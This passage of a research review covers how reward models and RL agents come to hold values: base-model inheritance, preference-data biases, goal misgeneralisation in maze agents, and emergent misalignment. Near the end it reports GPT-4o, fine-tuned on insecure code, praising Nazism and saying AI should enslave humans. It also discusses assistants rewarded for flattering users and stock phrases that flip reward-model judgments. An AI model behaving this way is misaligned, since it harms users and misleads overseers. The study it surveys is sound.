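The study grew out of a test that several of the same researchers ran in 2025. They had reward models score every token in the vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" One developer had trained two of the models on the same preference data. The one built on Gemma scored variants of "Love" highest, while the one built on Llama favored variants of "Freedom". Across ten reward models, the choice of base model accounted for 27 percent of the variance in how much their token rankings differed.

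In the 2026 study, Christian and colleagues gave 54 versions of the question to ten reward models that ranked highly on RewardBench, a public test. Half the versions asked for the best thing and half for the worst. Scoring each word takes a separate run of the network, so the team scored only words from two dictionaries that psychologists compiled. One dictionary lists words about agency, meaning individual goals ("success", "skills"), and communion, meaning relationships ("friends", "love").

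The six Llama-based models ranked agency words higher as answers to "the best thing" than the four Gemma-based models did, while the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. For "the worst thing", both differences reversed. The gaps were about 0.4 standard deviations, a medium-sized effect. The team also searched the full vocabulary for the ten highest-scoring answers. In the Gemma-based models, an average of five were communion words and none were agency words. In the Llama-based models, an average of 3.7 were communion words and 2.3 were agency words. Both families therefore favored communion words among their top answers, but the Gemma-based models did so more strongly.

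The reversal matters because a model might score certain words highly whatever the question. For example, authority words in the second dictionary, which covers five moral concerns, ranked higher in the Llama-based models both as the best thing and as the worst. This is poor evidence that those models value authority. Of the five concerns, only care showed a clear reversal.

The Gemma-based models were also mostly larger, with three of the four at 27 billion parameters and none of the Llama-based ones above 8 billion. Comparing existing reward models can't separate the effect of model family from that of size, so the team also examined the base models and trained its own reward models.

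### Tracing the difference to the base models

If reward models inherit the difference, the language models they start from should have it too. Christian and colleagues measured the probability that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B assigned to each of 82 agency and communion nouns as an answer. The assistant versions, which reward models start from, had the same pattern, including the reversal. The versions that had only been pretrained had it too, so the difference existed before either company turned its model into an assistant.

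The team also treated the difference between two language models as a reward model in its own right. Reinforcement learning with a penalty for drift has a known ideal result. It multiplies the starting probability of each answer by e^(r/β), where r is the answer's score and β is the weight of the penalty, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Working backwards, there is a score that would turn any language model into any other:

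r(y) = β log(q(y) / p(y)) + constant

Here p(y) and q(y) are the probabilities of answer y under the first and second models. Very rare tokens distort this score. If a nonsense token has a probability of 10^(−20) under one model and 10^(−12) under the other, the log ratio is about 18. For a sensible answer whose probability rises from 0.05 to 0.5, it is only 2.3. Christian and colleagues therefore weighted the log ratio by the average of the two probabilities:

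weighted score = ½(p + q) × (log q − log p)

The sensible answer now scores about 0.63, and the nonsense token scores almost zero. To check the measure, the team trained a copy of Gemma to answer with ten words, including "obedience" and "hierarchy". Those words made up the measure's top ten.

Among 85,517 shared tokens, "Freedom" scored highest for the step from Gemma 2 2B to Llama 3.2 3B, and "Love" scored second lowest, above only a formatting mark. "Freedom" also scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Gemma with a Llama model, across sizes from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. The gap generally grew with model size, so it isn't limited to small models. Some of the growth may come from the weighting, because a model that concentrates its probability on one answer produces larger scores.

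### From 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons

To see how preference data change the difference, the team trained pairs of reward models, one from Llama 3.2 3B and one from Gemma 2 2B, with identical settings and the Bradley–Terry loss. They trained one pair on the roughly 77,000 comparisons in Skywork, a public dataset, and other pairs on about 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 or 106,000 comparisons from a second dataset, Unified Feedback. Training made two passes through each model's data.

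In the Skywork run, the gap was widest at the start and narrowed over the first few thousand steps. The rankings settled about a third of the way through the run, after about 50,000 comparisons at 16 per step, but part of the gap remained. The rest of the first pass and the whole second pass did little to close it. By the end, the two models had moved towards each other. Scores for agency words such as "choice" had risen in the Gemma-based model, while those for "neighbors" and "volunteers" had fallen. In the Llama-based model, "families" and "compromises" had risen and "accuracy" had fallen.

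Models trained on more comparisons ended up with more similar values, whichever dataset the comparisons came from. The difference between the models faded after about 100,000 comparisons. This figure is uncertain because it comes from two base models and one pair of values. It also counts all comparisons, and probably few of them bear on whether freedom matters more than love, so a developer who collected comparisons that set agency against communion might need far fewer. The convergence shows that shared data moved the models towards a common ranking, but not that this ranking matched the raters' own.

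The figure did not apply to Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B. The reward model built on it favoured communion even more strongly than the Gemma-based one. Its gap did not narrow during the Skywork run and may have widened. After 106,000 comparisons, the model still differed from both others.

Another team's reward models, also built on Gemma and Llama, differed greatly after more than 630,000 comparisons. That team's method keeps the layer the base model uses to predict text and penalises changes that would harm its writing ability, so it may preserve the base model's values along with its skills. Christian and colleagues didn't test the method's effect separately, so the large gap is weak evidence about how much data is needed to change a model's values. They cite independent work by Murthy and colleagues, who also found that differences between base models narrowed in training without disappearing.

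The study is also limited by its small models, two dimensions of value and one-word answers. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, doubt that one-word tests reveal much about ordinary use. The 2025 work found similar patterns in answers of up to nine tokens, which is somewhat reassuring. But Christian and colleagues didn't train assistants against their reward models, so the effect on an assistant's behaviour is an inference.

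Developers also need a model to learn many values at once. Im and Li (2024), in *Can DPO Learn Diverse Human Values?*, derive how the data requirement grows with their number. They study direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains an assistant on comparisons without a separate reward model. Suppose the data cover K values, with Q examples that express each value and Q that oppose it. Under their assumptions, the error rate on new cases is very likely to be at most

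2KQ² e^(−Q/45)

For ten values, this bound falls below 5 percent at about 880 examples on each side of each value. For a hundred values, about 1,000 are enough, because the bound falls exponentially as examples are added. In experiments with up to 16 personality traits and opinions, Llama 3.1 8B learned more slowly as the number of traits and opinions grew. The bound makes the generous assumptions that each value has its own direction in the model's internal representation, the labels contain no mistakes, and the test cases resemble the training cases. It therefore applies to values that the data separate cleanly, and doesn't help when truth and agreement coincide in the data.

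### One architecture, different values

Llama, Gemma and Qwen are all transformers, so using a transformer can't explain why their reward models differ. The models differ in their pretraining text, their tokenizers, and design details such as the arrangement of their attention layers. Christian and colleagues compared finished models, which vary in all these ways at once.

Pretraining text is the most likely source of these values. An untrained transformer has no preference for "freedom", so a design detail could matter only by changing what the model learns from its text. A cleaner experiment would pretrain one design on two bodies of text and two designs on the same text, then build reward models from all of them. Testing whether other architectures pass on their pretrained values to the same degree would also require a base model that isn't a transformer.

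### What raters reward without meaning to

Preference data can also give a reward model tendencies that no rater intended. Movva and colleagues looked for these in seven public datasets. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents each input with only a few active features, on the differences between the two responses in each pair. They then had a language model describe each feature and used a regression to estimate how much the feature changed a response's chance of being preferred, holding length constant.

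| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in win rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 |
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 |

The Community Alignment raters seem to have disliked advice about sustainability because it was irrelevant, since most of the prompts had nothing to do with the environment. Hostility to environmentalism probably doesn't explain the result, because three-quarters of the raters placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. A reward model trained on their choices could learn to penalise sustainability itself rather than irrelevance, and apply the penalty even to questions where sustainability is relevant.

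Datasets also contradict one another. Flippant jokes helped a response on Reddit and LMArena but hurt it in HH-RLHF, so a developer who mixes these datasets is training on conflicting judgments. And if both responses in every pair are equally traditional, a developer can't learn from the dataset what raters think of tradition.

Changing a small number of labels can make a large difference if a developer knows which ones to change. LMArena users often voted for a response that complied with a toxic request over one that refused. Movva and colleagues reversed the labels on the 1,000 pairs where this feature was strongest and trained a reward model from Llama 3.2 3B. Its accuracy on the safety questions in RewardBench 2 rose from 8.9 to 46.2 percent (guessing would score 25), while its accuracy on other subjects held steady. The contrast with 100,000 ordinary comparisons suggests that the choice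 of data matters at least as much as the amount, although refusing toxic requests is a different kind of tendency from valuing freedom over love.

### Reweighting the same comparisons

In most preference data, a response's length helps predict whether raters preferred it. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) cites a finding that raters chose the longer response in 56 to 63 percent of pairs across several open datasets. Reward models learned a strong link between length and score from this mild tendency. This is unsurprising given theories of simplicity and spectral bias, since length is much easier to represent than correctness.

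Wang and colleagues used RM-Bench to test whether a response's style sways reward models more than its correctness. The benchmark pairs correct and incorrect responses, which may be short, detailed, or detailed with formatting. The correct response has the more elaborate style in easy pairs, while the incorrect one does in hard pairs. A reward model built on Gemma 2 9B and trained on Skywork preference data chose the correct response in only 42.4 percent of the hard pairs.

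The researchers then tried to fix this without collecting new judgments. They sampled many slight variations of the trained model's parameters and recorded the error on each training comparison and on the test pairs. If the error on a comparison tends to fall when the error on hard pairs falls, giving that comparison more weight should help with hard pairs. They used these relationships to calculate weights for 74,508 comparisons, chosen so that training with them should make the model worse on easy pairs and better on hard ones. About 5 percent of the weights were negative, and for those comparisons they swapped the preferred and rejected responses. They then trained the model again from the start.

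| RM-Bench pairs | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, reweighted data |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 87.6% | 73.6% |
| Same style | 70.6% | 69.1% |
| Hard | 42.4% | 56.6% |

Accuracy on pairs with matching styles hardly changed, so the reweighting reduced the influence of style but did not make the model a better judge of content. Accuracy on hard pairs rose from 29.9 to 65.9 percent for chat but stayed at about 29 percent for code. RM-Bench supplied both the target and the test, which makes the method look better than it is. On RewardBench 2, which the team used only to choose settings, accuracy fell by 1.4 points.

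The method had a serious side effect: accuracy fell by 44 points on RM-Bench's easy pairs for questions that sound dangerous but deserve an answer. Wang and colleagues traced most of the fall to 2,112 training comparisons in which raters had preferred a full answer to a short refusal. The method had cut the average weight of these comparisons to 0.27, apparently in part because the preferred response was so much longer. When the team restored their weights to 1, the fall shrank to 13 points and the improvement on hard pairs remained. The longer response in these comparisons was also the one that helped the user, so discouraging the model from favoring length had also discouraged it from favoring helpful answers.

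The weights calculated for Gemma 2 9B also raised accuracy on hard pairs by 16 points for the 2-billion-parameter version and 13.6 points for the 27-billion-parameter version, but by only 2.8 points for Llama 3.1 8B. The base model therefore seems to partly determine which comparisons teach a model to rely on style.

Another remedy is to add pairs of equally good responses that differ only in the misleading cue, and label them as ties. According to Wang and colleagues, Moya and colleagues proved in a simplified model that such ties reduce reliance on the cue without harming what the model learns about quality. In the approval example, this would mean pairing a long true answer with a short true one and marking them equal. To rule out the twelve rules that depend on length, some of the pairs would have to come from the unseen half of the table. The added pairs would not help decide between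 "true" and "agrees".

### Choices that change with the wording

Developers can also collect far more data. The developers of Skywork-Reward-V2 selected 26 million comparisons from a pool of 40 million, and their models resist length and formatting cues unusually well. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) still found cases where two of these models reversed a correct choice after changes meant to preserve the meaning. An older model trained for safety also did this.

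The researchers tested ordinary reward models by changing responses in two ways. First, GPT-4o repeatedly reworded the parts of each response that most affected its score until the model's choice flipped. Second, the researchers added stock phrases. For example, one reward model correctly preferred August 2, 1776, to July 4 as the date the Declaration of Independence was signed. It switched after they added a warning that the August answer might be harmful or misleading and an assurance that the July answer was helpful and safe.

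The examples don't show how often reward models fail in normal use, because the researchers searched for failures and kept only the cases where they found one. The added phrases are also a debatable test, since a person who couldn't check the date might reasonably take the warning seriously. The rewordings are better evidence of a fault. No sensible rater would change their mind over a synonym, and a choice that depends on one doesn't express a value if we take a value to be a stable tendency.

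Errors caused by added stock phrases were easier to repair than those caused by rewordings. The researchers trained a small correction to the reward score using features from a sparse autoencoder. On conversations about harmful topics, it restored the right choice for the Llama-based Skywork model in 81 percent of new cases with added phrases, but in only 21 percent with rewordings. For the Qwen-based model, the figures were 95 and 33 percent. A fixed phrase produces a recognisable pattern inside the network, while the effects of rewording are spread over many features.

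### Learning from ratings of 25 actions

A model should need less feedback to learn human values if it already groups situations as people do. *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths, 2024) tested this with 50 short descriptions of actions, such as "Pick up illegal items at the post office". People rated the actions on ten scales, including morality, honesty and fairness, and judged how similar the actions were to one another.

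A simple learner then received feedback on 25 of the actions and had to choose among the other 25. It could not change how it represented them. It worked from a fixed table of similarities between actions, which came from one of several language models. Its predictions depended on this table in the same way that feedback spreads through a kernel. Suppose the learner knows the ratings y₁ and y₂ of two actions, measured from the middle of the scale. If the two have similarity c to each other and a new action has similarity s to both, the predicted rating is

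s(y₁ + y₂) / (1 + c)

If people rate two actions −40 each, and a new action's similarity to each of them (s) and their similarity to each other (c) are both 0.6, the prediction for the new action is −30. If the learner wrongly sets s to 0.2, the prediction becomes −10 and the new action looks much less objectionable. Wrongly setting c to 0.2 gives −40, a smaller error. The learner's estimate of how similar new situations are to the ones people judged therefore matters most.

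The experiments also showed that learners did better on both old and new actions, and chose fewer immoral actions while learning, when their measures of similarity between actions were closer to people's. This held for every scale except the difficulty of an action, where the benefit disappeared on new actions, perhaps because difficulty varies so much from person to person. Human-like similarities were no longer the best choice when the length of each description replaced the ratings, so they aren't better for every task.

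Wynn and colleagues used kernel methods and did not train a transformer. Their learner also had up to 1,000 rounds of feedback on its 25 actions, so "few judgments" needs qualifying. Still, the results support the idea that a pretrained representation can make sparse feedback more informative. They also suggest checking whether a base model represents a flattering falsehood as more similar to a lie or to a kindness.

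### Inferring a new person's preferences from examples

Movva and colleagues adapted a reward model to individual raters on a single feature, whether a response uses paragraphs or bulleted lists. They estimated that 18 percent of raters in Community Alignment preferred paragraphs, while the general trend favored lists. Using up to 16 of a rater's conversations to adjust this preference improved predictions of that rater's other choices by only about 1 percentage point on a standard measure of ranking accuracy.

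Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, tried a more general method, a transformer that reads a set of one person's choices and predicts the next one without changing its weights. They proved that a simple version of this model can fail for some people even with unlimited examples.

The problem is easiest to see with one feature. Let θ be how strongly a person prefers the response that has it. Averaged over many choices, the model's summary of that person is tanh(θ/2), which is 0.46 when θ is 1 and 0.96 when θ is 4. The model estimates θ by multiplying this summary by a fixed number. If that number gives the correct estimate for a person whose θ is 1, it gives about 2.1 for a person whose θ is 4. The model then predicts an 89 percent chance that the second person chooses the response with the feature, when the true chance is 98 percent. With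 several features, the distortion can also change which response the model predicts a person will choose.

The theorem covers a transformer with one layer of simplified attention, and the failure comes from the transformer's fixed multiplier. Under the Bradley–Terry model, ordinary logistic regression can recover θ from enough varied choices, so Sun and colleagues go too far in describing the failure as a fundamental limit on what can be learned from choices.

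Their remedy is to record how long each choice takes, since people tend to decide faster when their preference is strong. If each choice is coded as +1 or −1, then in a standard model of decision-making the average choice divided by the average response time is exactly 2θ, which is 2 for the first person and 8 for the second. They tested both versions on simulated people, using the simplified transformer and GPT-2, a full language model with 124 million weights.

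| Model and information | Accuracy, familiar kinds of people | Accuracy, a new kind of person |
|---|---|---|
| Simplified transformer, choices only | 93.6% | 78.3% |
| Simplified transformer, with response times | 87.8% | 89.1% |
| GPT-2, choices only | 92.5% | 69.4% |
| GPT-2, with response times | 90.5% | 87.5% |

The theorem doesn't apply to GPT-2, yet without response times GPT-2 did worse on new people than the simplified model. This is probably because GPT-2's training included only two broad groups of simulated people. The meta-learned networks that Bencomo and colleagues studied also did badly on tasks outside the range of their training.

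The benefit was smaller with real people. In a dataset of 42 participants choosing between pairs of foods, GPT-2 predicted new participants' choices with 58.1 percent accuracy from four examples and 63.1 percent from sixteen. Adding response times raised accuracy to 60.5 and 70.5 percent. Response times may be harder to use for judgments of AI answers. Sun and colleagues note that they are difficult to measure reliably. The time a rater takes to compare two long answers also depends on reading speed as well as strength of preference.

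## Which goal a trained agent pursues when several fit its rewards

Because an agent acts, rather than only scoring responses as a reward model does, researchers can see more directly what it has learned to pursue. Several goals can fit the same rewards equally well, just as several values can fit the same preference comparisons. Researchers can train hundreds of small agents in mazes and video games under controlled conditions, which would be far too expensive with large language models.

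### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent stays competent in a new environment but pursues a goal its designers didn't intend. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) presented the first experiments that demonstrate it. The best known uses CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left of each level and earns a reward only by reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, so "reach the coin" and "go right" fitted the rewards equally well. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent still dodged enemies and obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

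Goal misgeneralisation differs from a loss of competence, where an agent might get stuck at the first obstacle in an unfamiliar level. It also differs from a badly specified reward, where the agent does something unintended that scores well. The CoinRun reward was correct, and the agent scored poorly on the new levels. This distinction is harder to make for an assistant trained against a reward model. If the reward model has learned to reward agreement instead of truth, an assistant that flatters its users is getting the reward it was trained on, and the misgeneralisation happened in the reward model.

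To tell whether an agent has learned the wrong goal or lost competence, Langosco and colleagues calculate whether its path is more probable if it is pursuing a goal or following an arbitrary rule. In a simple grid, a path that led straight to the goal's old position had a 99.99 percent probability of being goal-directed, compared with 7 percent for a path that got stuck. The calculation is impractical in larger environments, so researchers have to infer goals from behaviour there, which can mislead them. In *CoinRun* (2023), a rerun of the coin experiment, a standard agent got the coin in 59.1 percent of test levels, only slightly more than the 55.5 percent for a baseline agent. Without that comparison, the result would look like partial success.

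The original agent had learned two different proxies from the same rewards. Its actor, the component that chose its moves, had learned to go right. Its critic, which predicted future reward, made its highest predictions beside the wall at the end of the level, and the coin's presence made no discernible difference to them. When the researchers made the wall passable, the actor went through it all 114 times it got there.

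Placing the coin randomly in just 2 percent of training levels greatly reduced the problem. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Rohin Shah and colleagues found that varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find it anywhere. Both remedies require only small changes to the training levels, but a developer has to suspect that the coin and its position are confounded before using either.

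### What 108 maze agents preferred

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) tried to predict an agent's later preferences from its training history. Their agents were convolutional networks with 4.8 million weights that took an image of an 8-by-8 maze as input. An agent earned 1 point for reaching the goal object and lost 0.1 for each step that didn't reach it. The goal was a cross, plus, diamond or ring in black, red or blue, which made 12 possible goals. An agent rewarded for reaching red crosses could come to value red things, crosses or both.

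Twelve agents learned one goal each. The researchers then trained eight copies of each agent on a second goal, which was always red or black, producing 96 more agents. Each of the 108 agents then faced 276 pairs of objects, 100 times per pair. Some objects were green, or had one of two shapes that no agent had seen in training.

The agents chose consistently between such objects, although their rewards gave them no reason to. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent and predicted choices from the difference in scores, using the same logistic formula as reward models. Scores fitted to three-quarters of the pairs predicted the agent's favourite in 89.7 percent of the rest, excluding near-ties. This figure covers 298 agents and excludes another 190 that were trained with unrewarded objects in some of the mazes. The agents' preferences were therefore stable enough to count as values.

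Shape usually influenced the agents' choices more than colour did. An agent trained on red crosses strongly preferred crosses to red objects, but one trained on red diamonds strongly preferred red objects and responded only weakly to diamonds. Black had the least influence of any training feature, probably because the maze walls were also black.

Values from the first stage persisted through the second. An agent trained on blue diamonds and then on red crosses still strongly favoured blue objects and diamonds, although neither had been rewarded for 3 million steps. When the two goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the agent's preference for that feature, but the agent learned a weaker preference for the new one. For instance, training on red crosses after red diamonds made an agent value red more, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on red crosses.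 Reversing the order of two goals could change the result considerably if they shared a feature, but made little difference if they had nothing in common.

### Predicting preferences from the training history

Brown and Young explain these patterns with a method they call latent policy gradients. It replaces the network's millions of weights with ten numbers, one for each colour and shape, and simulates how training would change them:

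1. An object's value V is the sum of the values of its colour and its shape.
2. If the maze contains only the goal, the agent reaches it with probability P = e^V / (1 + e^V).
3. Each training stage adjusts the ten numbers by gradient ascent to increase P + τh(P), where h(P) = −P log P − (1 − P) log(1 − P). The second term rewards uncertainty, so the goal's value stops growing when it reaches 1/τ.
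4. A second stage starts from the values that the first one left.
5. In a test maze with objects A and B, the probabilities of reaching A, B and neither are in the ratio e^(V_A) : e^(V_B) : 1.

A matrix controls how quickly each feature gains value and how much training on one feature affects the others. The matrix, τ and a common starting value have 57 adjustable numbers in total, which the researchers fitted to the choices of all the agents at once. The fitted τ was 0.698, so the value of a trained goal approaches 1.43, which corresponds to an 81 percent chance of reaching it.

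Leaving out spillover makes the model simple enough to work through by hand. Each stage then closes the gap between the goal's current value and 1.43, and divides the increase between colour and shape in proportion to their strengths, much as the linear model of truth and agreement did. The fitted strengths are about 8.9 for crosses, 4.5 for red and 3.5 for diamonds. If all values start at zero, the results are as follows:

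| Training | Value of red | Value of crosses | Value of diamonds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red crosses only | 0.48 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Red diamonds only | 0.81 | 0 | 0.63 |
| Red diamonds, then red crosses | 1.02 | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| Red crosses, then red diamonds | 1.02 | 0.95 | 0.41 |

After training on red diamonds, red alone is worth 0.81, so the agent already values a red cross at more than half its target before seeing one. The cross shape therefore gains only 0.41 instead of 0.95. An agent offered a blue cross and a blue diamond would favour the shape it learned first. When it reaches one of them, it would choose the cross 45 percent of the time if it had learned diamonds first and 63 percent if it had learned crosses first. If the two goals shared no feature, training on them would change separate values, so their order wouldn't matter.

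The full model predicted the preferred object in 87.7 percent of clear cases, or 79.0 percent excluding runs in which the agent reached neither object. These results are on the data used for fitting, but the model's error hardly rose when Brown and Young held out a quarter of the training histories. A version that used only the last training stage did much worse, at 77.3 and 71.7 percent. One that used both stages but not their order nearly matched the full model, at 87.1 and 78.6 percent. Knowing everything an agent was trained on therefore helps prediction far more than knowing the order, at least for this model and these mazes.

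A harder test fitted the model to agents with one training stage and used it to predict the choices of agents with two. The model's average error was 0.185, about half the 0.378 from treating all three outcomes as equally likely. This is decent evidence that the method captures something about how values form, beyond summarising the choices it was fitted to.

### Does convolution explain the preference for shape?

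Brown and Young attribute the preference for shape to convolutional networks, in line with earlier work. One of the studies they cite, *Learning Inductive Biases with Simple Neural Networks* (2018), found that a convolutional network depended clearly on shape and much less on colour, but so did a simple network without convolution.

Convolutional agents have also shown the opposite preference, for colour over shape. Langosco and colleagues trained one to reach a yellow line in a maze, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 percent of the time.

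In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) traced much of this result to how computers store images. An image has separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow appears in both the red and the green. An agent can therefore find a yellow line using only the green channel, where a yellow gem is also bright but a red line isn't. When the line was green instead of red, many agents chose it over the gem. Shrinking the images for the original agent had also made lines invisible about half the time, and gems only about a fifth of the time.

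They trained over 1,000 agents and found that changing only the random seed could change which object an agent preferred. Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still navigating well. Brown and Young trained one agent per history, so any single agent's preferences could be due to its seed, but their averages across many agents are more reliable.

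Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested image classifiers on pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. When ResNet-50, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet photographs, named one of the two objects, it chose the one that matched the shape 22 percent of the time, compared with 96 percent for people. The researchers then trained the same architecture on photographs repainted in the styles of random paintings, so that texture no longer helped, and the network's figure rose to 81 percent.

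Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, achieved a similar shift without paintings by distorting colours, adding blur and noise, cropping each photograph less and training for longer. These changes raised ResNet-50's figure from 19.5 to 62.2 percent. Heavy cropping had probably encouraged the use of texture by cutting off objects' outlines. Architecture had a much smaller effect, and replacing convolution with attention made no substantial difference.

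Later work questions whether these networks relied on texture at all. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, point out that the 2018 pictures spread the texture across the background as well as the object, and that the human participants answered by clicking on icons that showed outlines. They instead weakened one cue at a time and measured how much of its original accuracy each network kept:

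| Viewer | Texture smoothed away | Local shape scrambled |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, basic training | 80% | 28% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 87% | 62% |
| Vision transformer | 92% | 64% |
| Vision transformer trained on images with text (CLIP) | 95% | 76% |
| People | 98% | 76% |

Better training brought ResNet-50 close to an ordinary vision transformer, and training with text brought a transformer close to people. Architecture may still matter, since some other convolutional networks continued to rely heavily on local shape. Comparing finished models can't show how much it matters, because they usually differ in training too. For this reason, *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) compares convolutional networks only with each other, and vision transformers only with other vision transformers.

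To test the effect of architecture, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, trained a plain feedforward network, a convolutional ResNet and a vision transformer on pictures in which colour, shape, size and orientation all predicted the label perfectly. All three networks relied mainly on colour, and the ranking of cues was stable across ten random starts. On photographs of faces, all three relied most on ethnicity, then gender, then age. Scimeca and colleagues attribute the shared ranking to simplicity, arguing that colour takes fewer bits to describe than shape and that networks that use colour occupy more of parameter space.

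Convolutional networks have favoured shape in one set of mazes but colour in another. They also favoured colour in a classification task, as did a transformer. Convolution alone therefore can't explain the preference that Brown and Young found. How clearly each feature appears in the images is a more likely explanation. In their fitted model, crosses were two and a half times as strong as diamonds, which a general bias towards shape wouldn't explain. Nobody has yet run their experiment with a transformer, so we don't know whether the architecture would change the ranking.

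### Training for the worst case

Developers could also change what training optimises, so that the outcome depends less on inductive bias. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises average reward, which allows an agent to do badly in rare situations. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies an objective that doesn't allow this. An agent's regret in a situation is the best achievable return minus the return the agent gets. Minimax training aims to minimise the agent's regret in situations that an adversary chooses to maximise it.

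Suppose a mouse gets a return of 1 for finding cheese, and the cheese is in the corner in 99 percent of training mazes. A mouse that always goes to the corner, and never comes across the cheese elsewhere, averages 0.99. If training stops once the average is within 0.01 of the best possible, it may stop with this mouse. If the cheese is elsewhere in 90 percent of later mazes, the mouse's average return will be 0.9 below the best possible. The first theorem shows more generally that some acceptable agent pursues the proxy goal, such as reaching the corner, whenever the share of training situations that separate it from the intended goal is no larger than the allowed shortfall in average return. Whether training finds such an agent still depends on inductive bias.

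An adversary would put this mouse only in mazes with the cheese elsewhere, where its regret is 1, so minimax training would rule it out. The second theorem covers every proxy. An ideal agent that can see the whole maze has zero regret in every maze, so an agent within 0.01 of the minimax optimum has an average regret of at most 0.01 on any mix of mazes, including the one it meets after training. The guarantee weakens if the agent sees only part of its situation or if the adversary is imperfect.

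Two of the assumptions are demanding. Developers must be able to train the agent in situations that separate the goals, although they don't need to know in advance which situations do so. They also need a reward signal that is correct in those situations.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea in three grid games. In two of them, agents given ordinary training pursued the proxy unless at least about 10 percent of the training levels separated the goals. In the third, the threshold was about 1 percent. The regret-based methods stored levels on which the agent seemed to fall short and trained it on those more often. In the cheese-in-the-corner game, all of these methods succeeded when 1 percent of levels separated the goals. The strongest method also edited levels to make similar ones and used a program that calculated the best possible return exactly. It succeeded in all three games even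 when only one level in 100,000 separated the goals.

Developers rarely have such a program, so the realistic versions used the highest return the agent had achieved on a level as their estimate of the best possible return. This failed in a game where agents collect keys to open chests. Training levels had many chests and few keys, and agents learned to hoard keys. In levels with few chests, the agent rarely did well by chance, so the estimate was too low and the agent's regret looked small. With this estimate, the level-editing method did worse than ordinary training.

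When an assistant's rewards fit both telling the truth and agreeing with the user, an adversary would search for prompts on which a flattering assistant loses the most reward, and should soon find prompts from users who are mistaken. This helps only if the reward is correct on those prompts. If the reward model has also learned to favor agreement, it would give the flattering assistant the highest reward, and the assistant's measured regret would be zero.

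### From small agents to language models

Goal misgeneralisation also occurs in language models. *Institutional AI* (2026) recounts an example from *Goal Misgeneralization* in which Gopher, a DeepMind language model, evaluated arithmetic expressions and asked for the values of any unknown variables. Given an expression with no unknowns, it still asked a question. It had apparently learned to ask at least one question, rather than only when it lacked information.

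An experiment with a language-model agent suggests that pretraining can supply the competing goal. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), the agent solved every grid puzzle in which it needed a key to open a door. In other puzzles, a useless key still influenced its behaviour. The researchers conjecture that the agent learned to associate keys with progress in games from its training text, but they didn't test this by changing the text. Langosco and colleagues' maze agents also collected useless keys, but they had learned to do so from rewards in the same game.

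A language model can read its goal in a prompt, whereas a small maze agent has only its rewards to learn from. A clear instruction could therefore resolve an ambiguity that would mislead the maze agent, though the attraction to useless keys shows that it doesn't always.

Of the maze results, the persistence of early values is the most likely to carry over to language models, since reward models trained on the same comparisons also keep some of their base models' preferences. The mechanism may differ, because the first stage of maze training rewarded a single goal, while pretraining rewards predicting text by people with many conflicting goals. It is less clear that an old value that already earns the reward would keep a language model from learning new ones, as happened in the mazes with crosses after red diamonds. If it does, an assistant that already tends to agree with people would learn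 little about truth from feedback when agreeing is enough to earn the reward.

The particular ranking of features shouldn't carry over to language models, because text has no crosses or colours. Latent policy gradients could in principle apply to them, but Brown and Young knew every relevant feature of their objects and assumed that the values of those features add up. Researchers would first have to find the features a language model uses, and many human values don't add up this way. For example, an honest answer may be good in most conversations but harmful when it reveals someone's hiding place.

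## Narrow training and broad changes in values

Fine-tuning a language model on examples from one narrow field can change how it answers questions about unrelated subjects. When the change is for the worse, researchers call it emergent misalignment. As with the approval table, the training examples fit more than one rule. A model fine-tuned only on bad code could learn to write bad code or to behave badly in general.

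### Insecure code and unrelated questions

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) describe in *Nature* a series of experiments whose first results appeared in February 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained an undisclosed security flaw. As expected, the model then wrote insecure code for more than 80 percent of new requests. But it also gave harmful answers about 20 percent of the time to selected questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. The original GPT-4o gave no harmful answers to these questions. GPT-4.1, a newer model, gave them about 50 percent of the time after the same training. Some of the harmful answers praised Nazi ideology or asserted that AI should enslave humans.

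Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) report in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* that experts in a pre-registered survey failed to predict the result.

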